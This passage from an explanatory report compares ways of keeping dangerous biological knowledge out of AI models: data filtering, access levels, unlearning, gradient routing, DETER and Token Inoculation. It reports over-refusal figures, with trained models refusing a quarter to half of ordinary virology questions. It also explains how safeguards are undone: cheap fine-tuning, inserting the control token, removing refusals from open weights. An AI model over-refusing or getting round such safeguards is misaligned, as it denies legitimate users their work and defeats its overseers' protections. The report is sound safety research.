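- Predicting the effects of mutations. The researchers compared the models' scores with 217 sets of laboratory measurements, 31 of them on viral proteins, and calculated how well the rankings agreed. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.
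- Predicting which amino acids touch when the protein folds, although they are at least 24 positions apart in the chain.

These are the changes on viral proteins after the researchers removed all viral proteins from training:

| Parameters | Loss on hidden amino acids | Rank correlation for mutations | Precision on contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.001 | no material drop |
| 35 million | +0.019 | −0.002 | no material drop |
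| 150 million | +0.074 | −0.019 | −1.6 points |
| 650 million | +0.125 | −0.068 | −1.7 points |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | −0.124 | −2.8 points |

A loss 0.173 higher means the model typically assigns the correct amino acid a probability about 16% lower. The drop in the mutation test was statistically significant only for the two largest models. On non-viral proteins, the loss changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size, and the largest filtered model did slightly better at predicting contacts.

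Filtering had a greater effect on larger models because they learn more from viral data when they have it. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196, while the filtered model's rose by only 0.071. On non-viral mutations, the two improved almost equally, by 0.232 and 0.231. This is a cleaner separation than the text filters achieved, perhaps because it is easier to establish where a protein comes from than whether a paragraph is dangerous.

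Removing more data had diminishing returns. The widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest, but raised the 650-million-parameter model's loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much.

### What the average hides

Most of the increase in loss came from one family of viruses, the Retroviridae, which includes HIV. In the largest model, this family accounted for about 77.5% of the total increase among families with at least 20 test sequences. The results below, for the 650-million-parameter model, show how unevenly filtering affected different groups of viruses. The groups don't overlap, and "pathogens of concern" are viruses on American or international biosecurity control lists.

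| Group of viral proteins | Test sequences | Increase in loss | Share of the total increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viruses of bacteria, and unclassified viruses | 1,462 | 0.029 | 6.5% |
| Other viruses that do not infect humans | 1,472 | 0.027 | 6.2% |
| Human viruses that are not pathogens of concern | 1,461 | 0.361 | 81.6% |
| Pathogens of concern, except influenza A | 493 | 0.070 | 5.3% |
| Influenza A | 273 | 0.008 | 0.3% |

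The average increase was 0.125. For the pathogens of concern it was little more than half that, and for influenza A it was about a sixteenth of the average. A developer who published only the average would overstate how much the filter does against the viruses that worry governments most.

The mutation test shows the same pattern. For the largest model, the correlation fell by an average of 0.124 across the 31 viral datasets. Just over half of the total drop came from the six Retroviridae datasets, where the average fall was 0.342. The correlation fell by only 0.018 on the nine datasets from the influenza family. It fell by 0.294 on the three datasets from the family that includes dengue and Zika, but with so few datasets the researchers could not be confident that the drop was real.

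Filtering can't lower performance much where the unfiltered model was already weak. If an unfiltered model's correlation is 0.6 for one virus and 0.1 for another, and filtering brings both to 0.1, the average falls by 0.25 even though the correlation for the second virus is unchanged. In the experiment, the unfiltered models predicted Retroviridae best by a wide margin, and filtering generally reduced performance more on families they had predicted well.

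A small drop therefore doesn't mean that the filtered model is dangerous, since it may perform poorly on influenza with or without the filter. But that protection comes from the model's weakness, which a better model might not share. ESM-2 models perform worse on viral proteins than other protein models do. Filtering might reduce a stronger design's performance more, or the design might learn enough from other proteins to make filtering less effective. Maiwald and colleagues tested only one design and trained each model only once, so their experiment can't show which would happen.

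### Restoring the missing viruses

The researchers next fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. This restored average performance to the level of the unfiltered model at every size. The largest model took 12 to 20 hours on one processor to recover its ability to predict hidden amino acids. At $4 an hour, that cost $47 to $79, compared with about $15 for the 650-million-parameter model. Larger models learned more from each training step but had more to regain. As with the recovery costs for language models, these figures exclude the work of finding the data, although most of the relevant protein sequences are public.

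Fine-tuning restored performance unevenly. The fine-tuned models still did worse than the unfiltered model on some mutation datasets, and they became slightly worse at non-viral proteins. The 650-million-parameter model needed less computing to recover its performance on pathogens of concern than on viruses that infect bacteria, and its performance on influenza A had recovered by the first check. So the viruses on which filtering had worked least well were also among the easiest for fine-tuning to restore.

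Even data that the filter allowed restored some of the ability. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its gap with the original unfiltered model in predicting viral mutations. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one remained clearly behind. Even so, ordinary protein engineering could weaken this safeguard by accident.

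### The Evo 2 experiment and its missing control

A year earlier, Black and colleagues had fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on genomes from 110 harmful human viruses. They fine-tuned another copy on viruses that infect bacteria, to check whether any improvement came from human viruses in particular. They then tested the original model and both fine-tuned copies on 12 human virus genomes held back from fine-tuning.

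They measured perplexity, which would be 4 for a model that guesses evenly among the four letters of DNA. On the held-back genomes, the median was 3.83 for the original model, 3.73 for the control, and 3.55 for the model trained on human viruses. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. The model trained on human viruses reached 2.16 on its training genomes, so it had learned those much better than it had learned human viruses in general.

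The researchers also tested how well each version could predict which mutations in a protein of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19, help the virus escape antibodies. None of the versions had trained on that virus. The score is the probability that a version ranks a randomly chosen escape mutation above a randomly chosen non-escape mutation, so guessing scores 0.5. The version trained on human viruses scored 0.59, while the original and the control did no better than guessing. EVEscape, a program built for this task, scored 0.8.

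This is some evidence that fine-tuning can restore an excluded ability, but the ability was weak. To save computing power, the researchers had also cut the length of DNA the model could process at once from a million letters to 4,096, which may have limited its performance.

The experiment had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. If an unfiltered version would have scored 0.6 on the escape test, fine-tuning restored nearly all the lost performance, but if it would have scored 0.8, fine-tuning restored less than a third. The control with bacterial viruses can't distinguish these cases. Maiwald and colleagues point out the missing comparison, and their experiment included an unfiltered model, though it tested protein models rather than Evo 2.

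GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* notes that undoing the data filtering of a biological model has historically taken time and skill. AI agents that can write and run the necessary code would reduce both.

### Five levels of access

If anyone with the missing data can undo a filter, one response is to control the data itself. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what an AI model could learn from the data. (They have no connection with the biosafety levels of laboratories, despite the similar name.)

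| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread to new hosts, survive outside them or evade detection | Users with verified identities |
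| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease, or resist immunity and medicines | Approval of each use, in a secure environment |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms | Screening in advance, in a secure environment |

At the two highest levels, researchers would send their programs to the data instead of downloading it, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Health researchers already work this way with patient records, through systems such as OpenSAFELY in England. Training a large AI model this way would be harder because it takes far more computing power. The operator would also have to keep the finished model's weights inside the system, since they could contain much of what the model learned from the data.

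Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would review the classification within a fixed time. The most worrying kinds of experiment would go to the board or its delegates. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would apply only to newly created data, and would cover private companies as well as government-funded laboratories.

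The proposal has prominent support, though that support is easy to overstate. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) says that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues say only that the researchers endorsed data controls in general, at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. They present the five levels as a way to design such controls. A version of the proposal also appeared in *Science*. That paper, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), describes the researchers' statement as an entreaty.

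NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes restricting the models instead of the data. It would sort biological AI tools by risk and check that users of the riskier ones have a legitimate purpose. This could control access to new models that developers keep on their own servers, but not to Evo 2 or ESM3-open, which people have already downloaded.

### Public data and open science

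The most obvious problem with withholding data is that much of it is already public. Rules for new data would not have prevented the $79 recovery, because Maiwald and colleagues used public sequences. Anyone can already download large numbers of the kind of sequences Level 1 covers, so restricting new ones would probably achieve little for well-studied viruses.

The case for withholding is stronger for functional data, which are laboratory measurements that link a change in a virus to a change in its behaviour. These measurements are expensive, and many don't exist yet. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that models need them because a sequence alone doesn't reliably show how a virus will behave. They acknowledge that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses thrive, and that the levels would need revision if models can generalise far enough from sequence data.

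The protein experiment gives the proposal some support. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the training data, the models mostly got worse at those families and not at others. The models evidently couldn't easily make up for the missing data. By the same logic, controls would protect mainly against models of the families they covered. Removing existing data changes little for viruses that today's models predict badly, but new measurements might make a future model good at them, and an access rule could still restrict those measurements.

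Open-science advocates object mainly that restricting data would delay research. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes federal guidance that makes openness a standard for publicly funded data but allows sensitive data to be protected. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the committees that now control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and that scientists have found some decisions arbitrary. Restrictions could also slow work on vaccines, which needs much of the same data. Rosetta Commons (2025), a community of protein-design researchers, told the American standards agency NIST that it did not expect researchers to agree on the best safeguard.

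In the post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher who praises the proposal asks how it would have worked early in the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. But someone has to decide that an outbreak is significant, and fast sharing may matter most before that decision. Automatically releasing data on unfamiliar viruses would avoid the delay, but it would also release some data that later turned out to be dangerous.

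The rules would also need a legal basis. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, the United States has no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity, and its legally enforceable programme covers only certain agents and toxins. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that funding agencies such as the National Institutes of Health could write the first rules if Congress is slow to act, although those rules would not cover much of the private sector. In the long run, they say the system can work only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules, because a dataset that one country restricts could still be posted openly in another.

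## Suppressing or confining dangerous knowledge during training

Instead of deleting dangerous documents from a corpus, several research teams have trained models on them in ways meant to make the knowledge easier to remove or harder to use. They hope to fix two weaknesses of filtering, which misses some documents and leaves a model unable to provide the knowledge to anyone, including the scientists who need it.

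### Unlearning after training

The simplest alternative to filtering is to train on the whole corpus and then try to remove the knowledge from the finished model. RMU, the unlearning method that researchers most often use as a baseline, changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a text. Let h(x) be the activations for text x at one layer of the model during unlearning, and h₀(x) those of the original model. RMU adjusts the parameters to reduce

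‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

where x_f is text from the forget domain, x_r is text from the retain domain, u is a random direction, and c and α are settings the developer chooses. Reducing the first part makes the activations for dangerous text useless to later layers. Reducing the second keeps the activations for other text close to what they were.

Unlearning takes far less compute than pretraining, but fine-tuning quickly undoes it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested an unlearning method that trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens when it reads dangerous text. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens reversed most of the effect.

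An unlearned model may also give dangerous answers before anyone has fine-tuned it. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) asked a model treated with RMU the WMDP biology questions without the answer options. The model refused 0.4% of the questions and answered 91% wrongly. But a wrong answer can still contain real details, and at least one of three AI judges found potentially hazardous specifics in 13.8% of the responses, compared with 45% for the original model.

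### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

In ordinary training, any document can change any parameter, so what a model learns about virology is spread through the same parameters as everything else. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling which parameters each document can change. An ordinary training step on text x moves the parameters θ a small distance, set by the learning rate η, in the direction that lowers the loss ℓ. In its simplest form, gradient routing multiplies each part of that adjustment by a mask m(x):

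θ ← θ − η m(x) ⊙ ∇ℓ(θ; x)

The symbol ⊙ means that each parameter's adjustment has its own multiplier. For a dangerous document, the mask is 1 for a small reserved group of parameters and 0 for the rest, so training on it changes only the reserved group. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which should remove the knowledge.

Cloud and colleagues compared gradient routing with filtering on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, trying to remove its knowledge of stories about trees and forests. When they labelled every such story, filtering made the knowledge hardest to restore through retraining. When they left some unlabelled, gradient routing removed more of the knowledge than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories.

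This may seem odd, because both methods rely on the same labels. The researchers attribute it to an effect they call absorption. Suppose a model's prediction about some fact is a + b, where a is a general parameter and b a reserved one, and the correct value is 1. Labelled documents have already moved b to 0.9 and left a at 0. An unlabelled document on the same fact then produces an error of 0.1, which training corrects by moving a and b equally. a never rises above 0.05, however many such documents follow. With filtering there is no b, so the same unlabelled documents would eventually move a to 1. Real networks are more complicated, and a document that arrives before b has learned much will still change a.

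Absorption seems to extend to related subjects. In another experiment, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single position in the model's activations. After training, that position was also closely associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

Their test closest to dangerous knowledge gave less clear results. They routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", in a model of 700 million parameters. Removing the reserved parameters raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They repaired most of the general damage with a little fine-tuning, then retrained the model on two biology papers. After that, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology papers but only 0.03 higher on web text. The method had affected biology somewhat more than other text, but this showed only after the fine-tuning.

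### A version for uncertain labels

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that damages general ability less. It treats a document according to how sure the developer is about it:

- If the document is clearly in the forget domain, only the reserved parameters change.
- If it is clearly harmless, the program switches the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
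- If the developer is unsure, ordinary training changes everything.

This method suits documents like the safety agency's report on the chemical plant explosion. With filtering, the developer has to keep or delete the whole report. With this method, the developer can leave it unlabelled, and if absorption works, the model stores the hazardous chemistry mostly in the reserved parameters and the rest of the report in the general ones.

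The researchers first trained a model of 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. They deliberately left about 144 million tokens of the Spanish text, a fifth of it, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved parameters, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it. By this measure, leakage from the unlabelled text into the general parameters was less than 1%. Leakage fell as model size rose from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

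They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier and included its natural mistakes. At any given level of general ability, the model had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data. Training it to the same general ability as a model trained on unfiltered data took 5% to 6% more computing.

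Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as after strict filtering that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It took 85 million tokens after filtering that removed only biology articles, and 13 million after RMU. The 7-million-token lead over the narrower filter may reflect a slightly weaker model rather than better removal, because it shrank when the researchers compared models of equal general ability. All these results are based on loss, a measure of prediction error, because the models were too small for a meaningful test on the WMDP benchmark.

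*Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) extends the idea by automatically grouping the training texts by meaning and dividing the parameters into separate blocks. This could help developers who don't know in advance which subjects they will need to remove.

### One model with several modules

Roland and colleagues extended gradient routing to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. Training on virology always updates the virology module but updates the shared parameters only some of the time. During ordinary training, the program occasionally switches on a module at random so that the shared parameters work with or without it. The developer can later run the model with any combination of modules, so four modules give 16 versions.

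Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says the approach is appealing because it saves money. With filtering, a developer that wants one version for the public and another for a vetted biosecurity laboratory has to train two models, which would be prohibitively expensive for frontier models.

Roland and colleagues measure what a version knows about a subject by finding how far through training an ordinary model was when it had the same loss on that subject. A ratio of 0.6 means the version predicts the subject as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. In a small experiment with children's stories, a version with the module for alien encounters scored 0.99 on stories about them. On stories about deadlines, whose module was off, it scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model trained on filtered data. The last two ratios are high for a subject the models weren't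 supposed to know, presumably because most of what helps to predict one children's story helps to predict another.

The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. GRAM performed nearly as well as five separately filtered models while using about as much compute as training one. Its results were also similar to filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and both methods removed more knowledge as the models grew. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and at 5 billion parameters GRAM had an anomalous score on the subject it was meant to keep, which they attribute to their settings.

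A simpler approach, training a base model without the sensitive subjects and then fine-tuning a small LoRA add-on for each one, did nearly as well. With complete labels it also came close to filtering, but the add-ons, unlike GRAM's modules, interfered with each other when several were active.

Instruction training changes the parameters after the modules have formed, and Roland and colleagues don't know how it would affect the separation. In their summary, they call the research preliminary and say that Anthropic has not applied it to its production models.

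### Training against the removed documents

DETER, the method that Glarou and Jaggi propose, starts with filtering and then uses some of the removed documents as examples of what not to learn. Most training steps are ordinary ones on a batch B of filtered text:

θ ← θ − η ∇ℓ(θ; B)

Before every fiftieth such step, the program also takes a batch B_F of removed documents and moves the parameters the opposite way:

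θ ← θ + cη ∇ℓ(θ; B_F)

This is called gradient ascent because it raises the model's error, or loss, on those documents. The setting c controls how strongly training raises the loss, and was 5 for most of the main models and 3 for the largest. Gradient ascent on a finished model tends to damage its general abilities, because the loss has no upper limit and the parameters can move far from useful values. In DETER, the ordinary training steps between the ascent steps repair much of the damage.

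The formulas leave out the running averages of past adjustments that modern training algorithms use. Glarou and Jaggi found that the two kinds of step need separate averages. With shared averages, the suppression looked much stronger at first, but nearly all the extra effect disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning. Sharing averages also did much more harm to the model's ability to predict biology papers.

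As in Glarou and Jaggi's tests of filtering alone, the forget domain was medicine, a harmless stand-in, and an attack succeeded once the model predicted medical articles as well as an unfiltered one. The suppression steps used the most medical quarter of the removed documents. These are the results for models with about a billion parameters:

| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
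| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| DETER | 2.09 million |

DETER's advantage over document filtering grew from 3-fold in the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, to 20-fold in the largest. That growth is encouraging, but an attack still takes little computation. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so an attack with 2.09 million tokens on a model with about one billion parameters needs about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, which a modern AI processor could do in about a minute.

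DETER's advantage also shrank when Glarou and Jaggi tested the models on medical questions. They continued the attack on the two largest sizes, to about 8 million and 16 million tokens, and by the end DETER was level with token filtering at both sizes. Rosati and colleagues found with the *Deep Ignorance* models that slow relearning can come from the way a model's parameters are arranged rather than from missing knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi leave open which explanation applies to their result.

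### Tying knowledge to a control token

Lee and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach. They argue that a model can refuse dangerous questions more precisely if it knows the answers. Their method, Token Inoculation, therefore keeps the knowledge in the model and attaches it to a control token, a special marker that ordinary text never contains.

The researchers start with a finished chatbot and train it further on biology papers. A program scores each sentence by how closely its wording resembles descriptions of laboratory manipulation rather than clinical medicine, and places the control token before the highest-scoring 40% or so. They then fine-tune the model on 2,000 questions about hazardous biology, with the token immediately before each correct answer. They also train it to refuse 500 of the same questions when the token is absent. The rest of the fine-tuning data is ordinary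 questions and conversations.

The results below are for Qwen2.5, an open-weight Alibaba model with 14 billion parameters. The questions are the WMDP biology set and a general virology exam.

| | WMDP correct | WMDP refused | Virology correct | Virology refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 0% | 53.6% | 0% |
| Trained model, no token | 10.1% | 86.3% | 45.2% | 25.3% |
| User types the token | 8.2% | 88.8% | 37.3% | 38.0% |
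| Provider supplies the token | 80.4% | 0% | 53.6% | 0% |

The model still refused a quarter of the ordinary virology questions. When the models had to write their own answers, standard refusal training led them to refuse 48% of the virology questions, compared with 30% for Token Inoculation.

To test whether knowledge helps a model refuse selectively, the researchers replaced some of the training answers with wrong ones, leaving between 30% and 100% correct. Across 24 runs, models that could answer more of the hazardous questions with the token present also tended to distinguish better between hazardous and ordinary questions without it, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.54.

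Token Inoculation suits closed models because the provider's software writes the token at the start of the model's reply, where a user's message cannot put it. The provider can add the token for an approved virologist and leave it out for everyone else. Someone who downloads the weights also controls the start of the reply, so they could insert the token and recover all the accuracy in the last row of the table. They could also fine-tune the refusals away. Lee and colleagues explicitly exclude this case and say that an open-weight release would need additional defences. Even in a closed model, a user who finds another way around the refusals can still access the knowledge.

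### Teaching with bad examples

Other researchers have argued for keeping some toxic text in pretraining. In 2025, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained small language models on ordinary web text mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan. The models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic at first, but their internal representations of toxicity were also more distinct from those of other concepts. This made toxicity easier to reduce by adjusting the models' activations as they generated text. After the same adjustment, models trained with a moderate share of 4chan text were less toxic than models trained on clean text alone.

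In 2025, Pratyush Maini and colleagues used a language model to rewrite harmful web pages in a safer form, and turned others into conversations in which the assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. They also marked harmful passages with a tag that helped the model avoid generating similar text later. In standard tests, their full method reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 38.8% to 8.4%.

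Lee and colleagues cite both studies in support of keeping dangerous knowledge in a model, but toxicity is a way of writing, and a developer succeeds if the model rarely writes that way. Hardly anyone needs a model's help to be abusive, so a determined user who gets an insult out of it does little harm. Dangerous technical knowledge, by contrast, can do harm if one capable person extracts it once. Adjusting activations also does not protect against someone who has the weights, since they can run the model without the adjustment.

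Rewriting has a similar problem. A developer can turn a hateful page into a useful explanation of why its claims are false. But if a rewritten page about a hazardous process keeps the technical details, the model can learn them. Removing those details amounts to filtering the page and adding a warning.

The studies may still be relevant to refusals, since Lee and colleagues' experiment suggests that knowledge of a hazardous subject helps a model distinguish it from related subjects. A more distinct internal representation might also make that knowledge easier to remove. Nobody appears to have shown that toxic or dangerous examples in pretraining make hazardous knowledge harder to restore after removal.

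### How the methods compare with filtering

| Method | Effect of mislabelled data | Cost | Tamper resistance | Trusted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The model learns from missed documents as usual | Low for one model, but each further version needs more training | Better than unlearning, though the margin varies widely | Needs a second model or further training |
| Unlearning after training | Little studied here | Low | Weak | The developer can keep the original model |
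| Gradient routing and GRAM | Removable parameters absorb much of what missed documents teach | 5–6% more computing in Shilov and colleagues' test | About the same as filtering | Built in |
| DETER | False alarms become examples of what not to learn | About 2% more computing, plus extra memory | Up to 20 times filtering in small models | Needs a second model or further training |
| Token Inoculation | Marking too much spreads refusals to harmless subjects | Further training of a finished model | Not designed for open weights | Built in |
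| Teaching with bad examples | Depends on the method | Rewriting a large corpus takes a lot of computing | Untested for dangerous knowledge | The knowledge may remain for everyone |

Gradient routing most clearly outperforms filtering when labels are missing. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half their data, models with the relevant modules switched off scored 0.60 on the subjects they were supposed to lack, while models trained on filtered data scored 0.85. However, the tests that hid labels mostly did so at random. A real classifier may consistently miss one kind of document, and absorption might work less well if those documents look very different from the labelled ones.

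False alarms do more harm with DETER than with filtering alone. A filter that wrongly removes the accident report only prevents the model from learning from it, but if DETER also uses the report for suppression, training pushes the model away from an accurate explanation of how to prevent explosions. Glarou and Jaggi reduced this risk by using only documents that the classifier scored very highly. In a test, 94% of those documents were medical.

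Researchers have tested tamper resistance in very different ways, which is why undoing a filter took 85 million tokens for Shilov and colleagues and 100,000 for Glarou and Jaggi. This is probably partly because Glarou and Jaggi's models could lower their loss by picking up the style of medical papers, while Shilov and colleagues' models already knew the style of Wikipedia. Roland and colleagues tested GRAM with only half a million tokens of fine-tuning and expect a larger attack to restore some knowledge, as it would in a filtered model.

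A developer could delete GRAM's sensitive modules before releasing a model's weights openly, and keep the full version for approved users. The developer would have to protect the full version from theft, since anyone who stole it would also get the modules.

None of these methods stops someone from giving a model the missing text. Shilov and colleagues expect their models to be as vulnerable to this as filtered ones. A reader of Roland and colleagues' summary asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can keep learning and infer missing knowledge. One person replied that the developer of a closed model could monitor the text it processes, and that processing millions of tokens of virology takes much more computing than using knowledge the model already has. With an open model, the extra computing would be the only remaining obstacle.
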